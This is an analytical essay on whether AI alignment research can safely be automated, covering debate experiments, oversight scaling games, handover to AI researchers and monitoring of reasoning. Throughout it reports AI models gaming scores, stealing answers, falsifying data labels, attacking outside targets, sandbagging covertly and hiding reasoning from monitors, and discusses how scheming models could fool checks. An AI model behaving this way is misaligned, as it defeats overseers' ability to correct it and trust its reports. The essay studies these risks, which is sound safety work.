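The best objection in the same discussion is that people will know AI-written research contains errors, even if they can't say where, and will give it less weight. Millions of AI-written papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones. On this view, the main problem is that automated research achieves much less than one would expect from its volume, and people are not especially overconfident.

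It seems plausible that careful researchers would behave this way. In the example, a company that allows for a 10% chance of a shared error correctly puts the risk at 1 in 11. But it can't get the 10% from the ten studies, so it has to estimate it some other way. If the true chance were 30%, the risk would be about 1 in 4. Discounting the evidence also can't make it stronger. A cautious company would learn that it doesn't know whether Agent 4 is safe, which is much better than false confidence but doesn't help it align anything.

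### Leike's proposals and Pfau's answer

Leike's *Alignment is not solved* came out before the AISI paper, but his ways of compensating for poor research judgement also address this kind of worry. He wants agents to try many ideas, filter the findings and repeat the best experiments. He also wants to make hard-to-check research scorable wherever possible. For example, researchers can score methods for limiting what a model can do by having other models attack those methods. For areas without a measure, he suggests that people write a detailed marking scheme, let agents optimise for it, see how they cheat, and revise it until cheating is difficult.

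The evidence is strongest for scoring, since Claude agents did well on scored problems, though they also gamed the scores. Revising a marking scheme works against cheating that people notice, but, like training on reviewers' verdicts, it could leave undetected cheating in place.

Repeating experiments would not expose an error that every copy of a model shares. Filtering proposals works less well when sound ones are rare. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 proposals are sound, and that a reviewer accepts 90% of the sound ones and 5% of the others. She will accept nine sound proposals and about 50 unsound ones, so roughly 85% of what she accepts is wrong, even though she judges most proposals correctly. Her filtering is still very useful if further tests can sort those 59 proposals with little effort, but if her judgement is the only test available, she cannot tell which nine are sound.

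Leike's team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. His best guess is that the ones with known answers don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that improve reasoning could not help. If he is right, the failure may have more to do with the tasks his team used than with research itself. But it would also suggest that researchers don't yet have good practice material for the skill they most want to teach.

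Jacob Pfau, a co-author of Bowkis's who now works on scalable oversight at Resolution, a new research organisation, responded to Leike's post in a comment. Leike's proposals depend on people being able to find the parts of a project that require judgement and check those. Pfau argues that the whole workflow requires judgement. An agent that writes new code for an experiment makes dozens of small decisions, too many for people to double-check, such as how to organise the code so that others can read it, what to plot, and which patterns look interesting enough to mention.

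This is a strong answer to Leike's point that decisions based on taste take up very little of his team's time. He was probably thinking of big decisions, such as which project to start. A researcher who leaves an odd result out of a graph may not notice that she has made a decision. But most small decisions don't matter much, and people tolerate the same problem when they rely on a colleague's code. The problem becomes serious when thousands of copies of one model make the same small decision in the same wrong way.

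Pfau also expects such errors to become more common. Today's models learn from people who wrote proofs and chose graphs so that others could understand them. Once models do work that no person has done, they will have fewer such examples, and training will depend more on which outputs people prefer.

### Learning from tasks that people can check

If people can't rate the work reliably, developers might train an agent on a related task that they can rate and hope the skill carries over. For example, they might want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because they already know those results. An agent that became good at this might have learned what makes models lie, which would also help it design new experiments.

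The agent might also have learned only how models behave on those particular tests. If the tests measure honesty badly, it will have become good at predicting a bad measure. The developers can't easily tell which has happened, because they would need to judge the new experiments, and they used an easier task because they couldn't do that.

Some people expect that training models on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will give them good judgement in general. Models write well even though good writing is hard to define, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can tell good writing from bad, so models could have learned it directly from human ratings. Models' success at writing is therefore poor evidence of how they would perform on tasks that people judge badly.

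Carlsmith is more hopeful. He divides research into three kinds: problems where progress can be measured with a number, ordinary science, and conceptual work that people evaluate mainly by thinking about it. He thinks much of alignment research is ordinary science, which people have a decent record of judging. He would automate that part first and have AIs run huge numbers of experiments on how training generalises and which oversight methods work. People could then use the results to help automate the conceptual part.

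He also distinguishes checking the output from checking the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow a textbook on string theory may still have good reason to trust it because she knows how physicists train and who wrote the book. People constantly rely on this kind of evidence about human colleagues, whom they usually believe to be doing their best, but they have much less of it about AI systems. If experiments could reliably show that a certain kind of training produces careful researchers, people would not need to check every paper.

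This seems the most promising way out of the circle, but it needs sound judgement early on, because the experiments on generalisation would themselves be alignment research and someone would have to decide how far the results apply to a more capable agent. People can recognise poor empirical work, as the experts who graded the papers by Kirgis's agents did. But those experts had spent months on the same questions, and few people will have that advantage with a paper on something new.

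### Debate

Developers could also try to improve the judgement itself. In debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Training then rewards the winning side. The judge does not have to check the whole argument, because each side has a reason to point out the other's weakest step.

For example, a reviewer might have to approve a program too long to read. One model tells her that the program is safe, and the other tells her that a certain line sends the user's files to an outside address. She can read that one line, and if the second model is lying, the first can show her what the line really does. The method relies on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood, at least when the two models are equally skilled.

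Irving is also one of Bowkis's co-authors, and in their paper they doubt that debate in its present form can handle a safety assessment. Breaking a large question into smaller ones still leaves some that need judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about Agent 4, which experts may disagree about. The method is still useful if the smaller questions are easier than the large one, but nobody knows how often this is true of alignment research.

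The other difficulty is combining the answers. Debate was designed around deductive arguments, in which one false step invalidates the conclusion, but a safety assessment combines many probabilities that depend on one another. In the ten-study example, a judge could correctly approve every study and still wrongly believe that the risk was 1 in 59,000.

An opposing debater could help here because it would have an incentive to point out that all ten studies share an assumption, which is an advantage over reading the papers one by one. The judge would still have to decide how likely the assumption is to be false, which is also hard to check. If both debaters are copies of the same model, both may miss the assumption.

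### How oversight holds up as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much harder oversight becomes as the overseen system grows more capable than its overseer. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to maintain it, and compared each model's skill at the games with its general ability.

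They expressed both as Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has a rating of G and its opponent has a rating of H in a particular game, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

A player's chance of winning is 50% when the ratings are equal and 1 in 11 when the player is 400 points behind. They measured general ability with Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. A gap of 400 points in general ability means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The gap in a game may be different, because general ability may help one side more than the other.

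The results below are for a general gap of 400 points, with the overseer allowed to work through a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next, as in the plan to align one generation at a time. Every step has to succeed, and the researchers used the number of steps that gave the best overall odds.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success | Effect of greater general ability |
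|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Help a group find the secret killer among them | 13.5% | Both sides improve, overseers faster |
| Debate | Choose the correct side after hearing both | 51.7% | Judges improve, debaters do not |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that another model put in a program | 10.0% | Attackers improve much faster than overseers |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% | Overseers improve, escaping AIs hardly do |

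The highest estimate, 51.7% for debate, may reflect less real oversight than the 13.5% for Mafia, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, while an overseer who played at random would almost never win the other games. With wider gaps, the estimates generally fall further, and the one for debate settles at about 50%. Engels and colleagues note that the United States requires the frequency of core damage in a nuclear reactor to stay below one in 10,000 per year. An overseer that fails about nine times in ten falls far short of that standard.

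The percentages are not estimates of how often AI companies would lose control. The researchers told the models to be deceptive, and a model that acts out an escape in a story may be unable to escape in reality. The hidden faults in the code were often obvious to people. More capable models were more likely to produce a fault that worked, but they were no better at disguising it. Even the strongest attackers did not do much better than 50% against the weakest overseers, so the 10% appears to be a projection beyond the contests that took place. It comes from extending straight lines and assuming that skill never levels off.

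The slopes of those lines are probably more useful than the percentages. They suggest that a chain of small steps helps most when general ability benefits the overseer more than its opponent. When the opponent has the advantage at equal ability, splitting the gap into more steps does not help, and a single step is best. For Leike's plan to be safe, the overseer therefore needs a task in which it has the advantage, as well as small gaps between generations. In this study, code auditing, one of the most practical tasks, became less favourable to the overseer as models improved.

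### Newer tests of debate

Engels and colleagues (2025) tested existing models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a Gemini model on mathematics problems. The model played two roles, solving each problem and criticising the solution. A weaker Gemini model judged whether the answer was right, voting eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

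Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the small difference at the peak, because on a task without known answers, developers couldn't see when accuracy peaked and wouldn't know when to stop training.

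Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critic's arguments. In early experiments the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limiting the critic to at most 150 words solved this but also prevented it from making detailed arguments, and a serious objection to a safety assessment could easily need more. Kenton and colleagues think debaters probably learn to exploit the judge by default. They discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

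Debate seems to help people and AI judges in different ways. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer.

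The starting figure was below 50% partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the subject. After the debate, people were right somewhat more often than if they had guessed. That is real progress against a misconception, but a judge who is right 58% of the time is not reliable enough to approve a powerful AI system. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but their statistics do not support this, because the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% could easily have happened by chance.

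Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people voted and the researchers weighted their votes. Discussion among similar judges helped less, because a lone judge who was right gave in more often than a lone judge who was wrong. The effect was reversed in diverse panels, which is another reason to want reviewers with different blind spots.

The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 went from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. This complicates automated research, because people can't judge debates about millions of results, so AI judges would have to decide most of them.

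*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers a possible explanation for the mixed results. In its experiments on code and logic, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Some judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, and took its word instead. A single critique brought most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

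It is unclear how much the contest between debaters itself contributes. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) found that extra rounds made the judge harder to exploit, but a critic that tried to improve against its opponent was hardly more useful than one that stayed the same. In a follow-up, Pfau found that averaging several critiques helped a lot, while searching for the most damaging one added little except in one coding experiment. Much of the benefit may come from getting several opinions, which help less when they all share the same mistake.

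Very weak judges might do better when models cooperate than when they debate. In an experiment in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step until they reached a consensus. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3% worse. Weak judges apparently find an agreed answer easier to check than an argument between two skilled opponents. But a consensus between closely related models could be very persuasive even when both are wrong.

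All of these experiments used questions with known answers, and Bowkis and colleagues want researchers to use such questions to test oversight of hard-to-check work too. Researchers could choose tasks that an expert can judge but a novice can't, then see whether a method of oversight helps the novice judge them. They could also use finished research that a model has not seen. If there were many papers to check, an agent could replace them with a few new studies that capture the original findings, and people would read only those. A second agent would test the new studies by trying to predict the original conclusions from them. This would save a great deal of reading but could preserve a mistake that all the originals shared.

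This work now has substantial funding. Resolution, whose founders include Irving and Pfau, aims for higher confidence in alignment than present methods allow. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is certain and that the rest depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs.

One test that Bowkis and colleagues propose would need no new theory. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would use AI assistance to look for them. Developers could then estimate how many errors their reviewers miss, but only for the kinds of error that someone had thought to plant.

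## Whether the AI researcher can be trusted, and when to hand over

Reviewers can estimate how many errors they miss by searching for ones planted in the research. This stops helping once the research is too advanced for them to evaluate. A company that still wants to use the research then has to rely on what it knows about the AI that wrote it. In Joe Carlsmith's distinction, the company is judging the process that produced the research rather than the research itself.

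Carlsmith argues that the less able people are to judge the output, the more they need to know about the process that produced it. If they can't judge the output at all, they have to rely entirely on what they know about the process.

Deciding whether to trust an AI researcher means predicting, from its behaviour on work people can check, how it will behave on work they can't. Developers can run experiments on its behaviour and try to make its reasoning or inner workings visible. They might also train a model to imitate one good researcher, then test whether it still imitates the researcher well on subjects left out of the training. If it did, they could trust the model about as much as they trust the researcher. Carlsmith calls it a very open question whether this would work.

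Scheming would make much of this evidence unreliable, because a scheming model has a reason to behave well wherever it expects people to check. It could also sabotage research meant to make its successors safe. Carlsmith concludes that if developers can't rule out scheming, their checks on the model's output have to be strong enough on their own. In that case, he would first look for another plan. If he found none, he would use the suspect model mainly for experiments and formal work that people can verify, and only until they had learned how to rule out scheming in later models.

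Carlsmith thinks people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, though he finds failure worryingly plausible. He thought the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming. He also argued that if human-level AI researchers arrived soon, they would probably resemble those models in their training, architecture and written reasoning. Models' written reasoning has since begun to change.

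### When people become a rubber stamp

People can still supervise an AI that is as good as the best human researchers, so a company doesn't have to hand over as soon as its AI can do the work. But a company could also hand over without deciding to. Joshua Clymer imagines AI agents that complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day while a person approves the results. If she spent eight hours a day on approvals, she would have less than three seconds for each task. She would still formally approve the work, but the company would already depend on the agents' judgement.

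In 2025 Clymer proposed that handing over is safer than keeping people in the loop if the AI agents are both more capable than the people they replace at everything the job requires and more trustworthy.

He expects the first condition to be fairly easy to test. Researchers would question the agents and work alongside them for months. They could also train a model on data that excludes safety research from 2024, then see whether it rediscovers that year's results.

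By trustworthy, he means that the agents are about as safe as they appear in tests and will stay that way until the job is done. He offers four arguments that a company could combine to show this:

- The agents are not faking good behaviour, and they will notice and correct one another's faults.
- Automated checks would stop the agents from doing serious harm even if they wanted to.
- Other AI researchers have studied the decision under close human supervision, and more human work would hardly change their answer.
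- The agents have incentives to behave well, such as rewards for reporting one another.

He would much rather rely on the first argument and use automated checks as an extra layer.

Clymer asks only whether AI agents would be safer than human employees. Employees leak secrets and make mistakes, so agents could meet this standard while the project remained extremely dangerous, as he acknowledges. The agents also have to be judged as a group, because one bad idea could spread through thousands of copies of a model even if each copy would pass as a trustworthy colleague. He therefore wants agents that fail in different circumstances from one another. That will be hard to achieve with closely related models, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had already begun to adopt goals from their peers.

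Critics replied that Clymer had left out the hardest part, what to do after catching a model scheming. If developers train the model until the warning signs disappear, they may have removed the scheming or only taught the model to hide it. Clymer suggested training against one detection method and checking the result with another. This could work if the two methods have different weaknesses, but he agreed that it would be tricky and developers would need to keep asking whether they were fooling themselves.

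### Good behaviour in tests

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, behaved much better than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol in most of the alignment tests that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes. One test recreated the situation that led to the Hugging Face attack by giving the models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to steal the answer from a system outside the exercise. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol made a substantial attempt to steal the answer in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none.

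Apollo Research ran a test closer to an alignment researcher's job, a simulated study of AI welfare. Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. When the instructions explained how inaccurate data would harm the welfare of AI systems, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. AISI found no cases in which Astra sabotaged AI safety research without prompting.

Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the outside account of the Hugging Face attack, as saying that a fall from a high rate to nearly zero looks like "whack-a-mole". He means that OpenAI may have suppressed particular faults without changing the drives behind them. OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to match the hacking test, though it does penalise cheating in general.

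Another AISI test gives Greenblatt's doubt some support. It simulated difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious action against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. So Astra misbehaved again when faced with a temptation much like the one it had resisted in OpenAI's test. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected its behaviour.

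Apollo's results are hard to interpret because Astra often wrote about being in a test. It did so in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. The samples in which Astra didn't mention a test would still be useful if it had taken them for ordinary work, but it may have had suspicions that it didn't write down, and Apollo can't count those.

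OpenAI got somewhat better evidence when it repeated its simulation of real coding work, this time with 54,218 tasks. The monitor found 34 cases of serious misconduct by Astra and 73 by Sol. Astra said it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. But when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model said this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases, so stated suspicion doesn't explain the improvement.

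However, the monitor judged misconduct partly by reading the models' reasoning, and Astra is less likely to write down incriminating thoughts. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from the monitor missing more misconduct. This probably doesn't explain all of it, because many serious cases, such as deleting a user's data, are visible in the model's actions.

### Reasoning that people can read

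In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper that called reading a model's chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor it, according to Gizmodo. A year later, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how much people can learn from Astra's chain of thought.

To measure this, OpenAI has a second model read Astra's reasoning and answer a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint changed its answer. OpenAI already knows the truth. The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores

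0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

while one that raises the alarm every time scores zero, because it clears nobody.

Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because it writes less, sometimes nothing at all, and leaves out what the monitor would need to know. The gap narrows when Astra reasons at greater length, but not in every test. In some cases a hint changed Astra's answer, and its reasoning gave a plausible justification without mentioning the hint.

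Astra can also do more reasoning without writing it down. According to Transformer, AISI found that it could solve mathematics problems this way that would take a human expert about half an hour, roughly ten times as long as the problems Sol could solve. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes. This ability grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI does not know why, but is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning to any significant extent.

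OpenAI's model Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when told to, and it could sandbag (deliberately do badly in a test) without being caught. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) emphasises that these findings come mostly from tests that included such instructions. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent text. If that is right, the misconduct Astra can conceal is mostly the kind that takes little thought.

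Sandbagging is especially troublesome in an alignment researcher, because it looks like a lack of talent. Leike's team failed to train models in research judgement in 2025, and nothing suggests that those models were holding back. But a company that gets mediocre safety research from a very capable model would want to know whether the model can't do better or won't. OpenAI says it would "likely be unable to catch it" if Astra tried to sandbag covertly. Transformer reports that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was "very worried" that Astra was already doing this on safety tasks it disliked. He gave no evidence in the quoted remark, and AISI's finding of no unprompted sabotage is some evidence against his concern. But AISI's test was also a simulation, and the behaviour he is worried about would be hard to detect with a test of this kind.

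Future models' reasoning may be even harder to read. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly so the model can do more thinking before it writes anything. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The experts who spoke to Fortune were more worried that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

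Pachocki has promised to "withhold scaling" if OpenAI's ability to monitor alignment falls below a certain level, but Transformer points out that nobody outside the company knows what that level is. OpenAI regards Astra's alignment as the main safeguard and monitoring as an additional layer. This is a reasonable product design but a less convincing reason to trust Astra, because much of the evidence that it is aligned comes from reading its reasoning, which is a form of monitoring.

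### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is doing from its internal signals. In principle, their work could reveal a bad aim that a model never wrote down or acted on. Carlsmith thinks vast amounts of such research by AI systems would plausibly help people a lot in deciding how far to trust an AI. But this is a hope about future research, and in September 2026 OpenAI listed monitoring of a model's internal signals among the alternatives it was still investigating.

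Developers would also need a reason to trust the interpretability tool. They could train a model to have a hidden aim and see whether the tool finds it, but a planted aim may look different from one that emerged by itself. A sufficiently capable model might also manipulate its own internal signals. For now, interpretability can't justify a handover, but it could be valuable alongside other evidence because it may catch problems that behavioural tests miss.

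### What an honest researcher could still get wrong

Even perfect evidence that an AI is not scheming would not be enough to justify a handover, because an honest AI could still adopt a bad theory or decide to build a more capable successor before anyone knew how to align it. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt describes a handover in which AI systems do virtually all the work of building aligned successors, deal with outside dangers and make the strategic decisions. He argues that these systems must be wise and competent at work that nobody can check, as well as not scheming.

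He suggests comparing the AIs with a group of fairly virtuous human safety researchers whose judgement matches that of the best experts. The AIs would have to maintain that standard through the equivalent of decades of work, with perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies running at 50 times human speed. They would have to avoid drifting from their aims or forming an echo chamber in which nobody can change their mind. They would also have to let people correct them or shut them down through an official process.

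The best experts in this field disagree about almost everything important. Greenblatt still thinks the judgement of Rohin Shah of DeepMind or Nate Soares of MIRI would be good enough in an AI researcher, even though those two disagree enormously. He expects experiments to settle many disputes, so poorer judgement would mostly slow the work, perhaps by a factor of five.

That seems too optimistic. An AI that shared Soares's views would presumably refuse to build the next system, while one that shared Shah's might go ahead. If Soares is right, the difference between them is much more than a delay. Greenblatt fairly replies that human researchers would face the same disagreement if they did the work themselves. But human researchers work slowly enough for others to object.

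### Why Greenblatt would hand over early

Greenblatt would hand over to a system only slightly more capable than the minimum the job requires. He expects less capable systems to be less likely to scheme, partly because they can do less reasoning out of sight. People can oversee them more easily and have a better chance of containing them before the handover. If the handover goes wrong, people are a little more likely to recover, though he doesn't count on that.

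He doubts that the extra speed of a more capable system matters much. Suppose people need four months to prepare a safe handover, and the AI then has to do work that would take people two years. At 20 times human speed, the work takes about five weeks. At 500 times, it takes a day and a half. The faster system therefore cuts the total from about five months to four, but is more likely to be scheming. The slower system can also spend those weeks studying whether to hand over to a more capable one.

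Greenblatt worries that companies will keep putting off the handover because it feels frightening, and keep building more capable models because that feels like progress. He would much prefer that developers gain more time for safety work, and recommends handing over to a minimally capable system only if they can't get that time.

But nobody knows what the minimum is. Kirgis and colleagues' agents were much better at engineering than at research judgement. If AI acquires that judgement last, the first system with enough of it may be far better than people at programming and hacking. A system that learned as efficiently as the best human experts could also become superhuman quickly, because it could train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Greenblatt guesses that the job does not require such efficient learning, but he has no solution if it does.

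He recommends that developers work early on the skills that would otherwise delay a handover, such as conceptual research and strategic judgement. People could also hand over the work in parts. If an AI is good at everything except strategy, they could keep making the strategic decisions until a later system does better. This seems the most useful part of his proposal, because a company can try it on one type of work and take that work back if it goes badly.

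### How trust could grow

The first system does not have to be perfect if, as Greenblatt hopes, a good enough one will make its successors more aligned, wiser and more competent, and those successors will do the same. He calls the range of starting points from which this would happen the "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like it exists, but not about how it works or how hard it is to reach. If the first system starts well inside it, he puts the chance of success at perhaps more than 90%, even with only a small or moderate lead over other dangers. That estimate leaves out the risk that the system doesn't start there, which the tests of Astra were mainly meant to assess.

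Two illustrations with invented numbers show how much depends on whether he is right.

### Illustration 1: ten independent handovers

Suppose each generation of AI hands over to the next, ten times in all, and that each handover is 99% reliable whatever happened before. The chance that all ten succeed is

0.99^10 ≈ 90%

If each handover is 95% reliable, the chance is

0.95^10 ≈ 60%

A company would probably find it hard to tell whether a handover has a 99% or a 95% chance of success. Measuring the difference directly would take hundreds of comparable handovers, and even one failure would be unacceptable. Yet over ten handovers, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% at the higher success rate and about 40% at the lower one.

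The assumption that the handovers are independent is also doubtful. Greenblatt expects a good system to make the next handover safer, but a flawed one might make it more dangerous.

### Illustration 2: inherited error

Now suppose that every system has an error between 0 and 1, the share of its important decisions that are wrong. Each new system inherits its predecessor's error multiplied by *r*, and training adds a new error of 0.01:

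next error = *r* × inherited error + 0.01

If *r* is below 1, each generation corrects some of the faults it inherits. If *r* is above 1, the faults get worse with each generation, perhaps because a system with poor judgement also chooses poor methods for training its successor. The first system has an error of 0.01 in both cases.

| Generations after the first system | Error if *r* = 0.5 | Error if *r* = 1.2 |
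|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.099 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.322 |

When *r* is 0.5, the error settles near 0.02, where each generation corrects as much error as training adds. When *r* is 1.2, about a third of the important decisions are wrong after ten generations.

The quality of the first system matters little here. An initial error of 0.10 would fall to about 0.02 if *r* were 0.5, while an initial error of zero would rise to 0.26 if *r* were 1.2.

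In reality, *r* probably depends on how good the system is. A system with sound judgement may notice its small mistakes and correct them, while one with worse judgement may not recognise them. Clymer compares this to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back after a gentle push but leaves the bowl after a hard one. The quality of the first system would then matter a great deal, because it would determine whether mistakes were corrected or went unrecognised. Each generation also has to align something more capable than itself, which could push *r* up even if the process began well.

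### How to find out which case holds

A company can't learn much by watching one ordinary handover. After one generation, the error rates in the illustration are 0.015 and 0.022, or about 15 and 22 mistakes in a test of 1,000 decisions. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. It would be obvious several generations later, but by then people would have stopped checking.

Developers could learn more by starting with a model they know is flawed. If its error were 0.10, its successor's error would be 0.06 with *r* at 0.5 and 0.13 with *r* at 1.2. The successor would make 60 mistakes in the first case and 130 in the second on the same test, a difference that is easy to detect. Developers could run this experiment with small models and let the flawed one design its successor's training.

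Chen and colleagues came close to this when they had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 did well, but it was working to improve ten scores that people had chosen. After a handover, a system would have to find faults that nobody had thought to measure. In a better test, the researchers would hide the scores from the system and plant faults it had no reason to expect.

Greenblatt proposes a different kind of evidence in his Redwood Research post. Developers would train several versions of a model, varying the quality of human oversight and the length of the tasks, then test each version on tasks that are longer and harder to check than any in its training. If a version overseen by novices works as honestly and carefully as one overseen by experts, on problems that only the experts can judge, that would suggest that mistakes in oversight don't carry over much, as one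 would hope if *r* is below 1. If the version with novice overseers is much worse, its good behaviour probably depends on the quality of the checking and may not last once the work is too hard for anyone to check. Greenblatt doubts that the results would form neat curves, but even a rough trend would be more informative than another good score on a familiar test.

Greenblatt would also run long trials. At 50 times human speed, a one-month trial would contain about four years of human work. If the AI were going to work alone for five months after the handover, the developers would have to extrapolate to a period only five times as long as the trial. But people might need years to check four years of difficult research, so the trial could use a field in which they already know the answers, such as string theory, with the later discoveries removed from the training data. Unpublished alignment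 research would also work, and he suggests that MIRI has some.

These experiments are informative only if the model does not behave differently when it recognises a test. A scheming model would have a strong incentive to correct the planted faults, so that *r* appeared to be 0.5, until people stopped checking. Greenblatt therefore assumes that developers have ruled out scheming by other means before they rely on such results. The findings on Astra suggest that one of those means, reading the model's reasoning, is getting weaker. Even without scheming, he expects the tests to be "a huge mess" if developers have to design and run them in a few months, and much easier if they have a few years.

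## Whether alignment work can keep pace with capability work

Developers may not get the few years Greenblatt would like for testing an AI that does research, because the same system also helps build its more capable successor. Alignment research will keep roughly its present position relative to capability research if AI speeds up both equally, but will fall further behind with each new model if AI speeds up capability research more.

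Capability research may well speed up first, because its results are easier to measure. A company can let agents train models overnight and keep whichever scores best on a coding benchmark. Chen and colleagues used much the same method on ten known alignment failures, but only after people had found good tests for each one. Nobody has a test that measures whether the next model is safe overall.

This advantage has limits. New ideas in capability research can also be hard to judge, and one of the two questions that Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed on was about ordinary machine learning. Capability research also needs large training runs, and adding a million AI researchers doesn't add chips to train on. Greenblatt says in his Redwood Research post that he expects extra thinking, compared with extra computing power, to help safety work more than it helps capability work. If he is right,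 the balance should shift towards safety as AI labour becomes abundant, though perhaps too late for the first handovers.

### How much of the research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL3 the AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

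Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It led or collaborated on more than 90%. None of the work reached AL5, the level at which an AI would spot a problem, decide what to do, build and test a solution, and put it into use. Anthropic based the figures on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) adds that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

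The 26% is a share of the work and doesn't show how much faster the work goes. Even if Claude did its 26% without taking up any of anyone's time, total output could grow by a factor of at most

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

Tasks where Claude only collaborates could add to that. To double output, AI would have to save researchers half their time across all their work.

According to the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of progress that it can attribute to AI, and it decided that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the relevant autonomy threshold. thezvi objects that nobody who had read METR's report could be confident of that. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because 1.9 is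 less than 2 and METR's estimate concerns a different internal model. But METR's range extends to 3, so the rate of progress may already have doubled by the time Anthropic has clear proof of it.

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration*, a post from September, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and choose the priorities. The company's next target is an automated researcher by March 2028, which Daily Sabah describes as the point at which AI could essentially design and train the next generation with little human involvement. OpenAI may miss that target, but if it doesn't, alignment researchers have less than a year and a half before AI reaches that point. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that AI can't yet build its successors independently but might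 be able to soon.

People can already check only a tiny part of the automated work directly. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked all their actions in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Mint reports that a slower system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and passed about 50 on to people. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two in every 1,000, so people saw roughly one transcript in every one or two million. Anthropic could easily pay people to read more, but any realistic number of reviewers would still see only a tiny share, so its oversight depends on whether the automatic systems flag the right cases.

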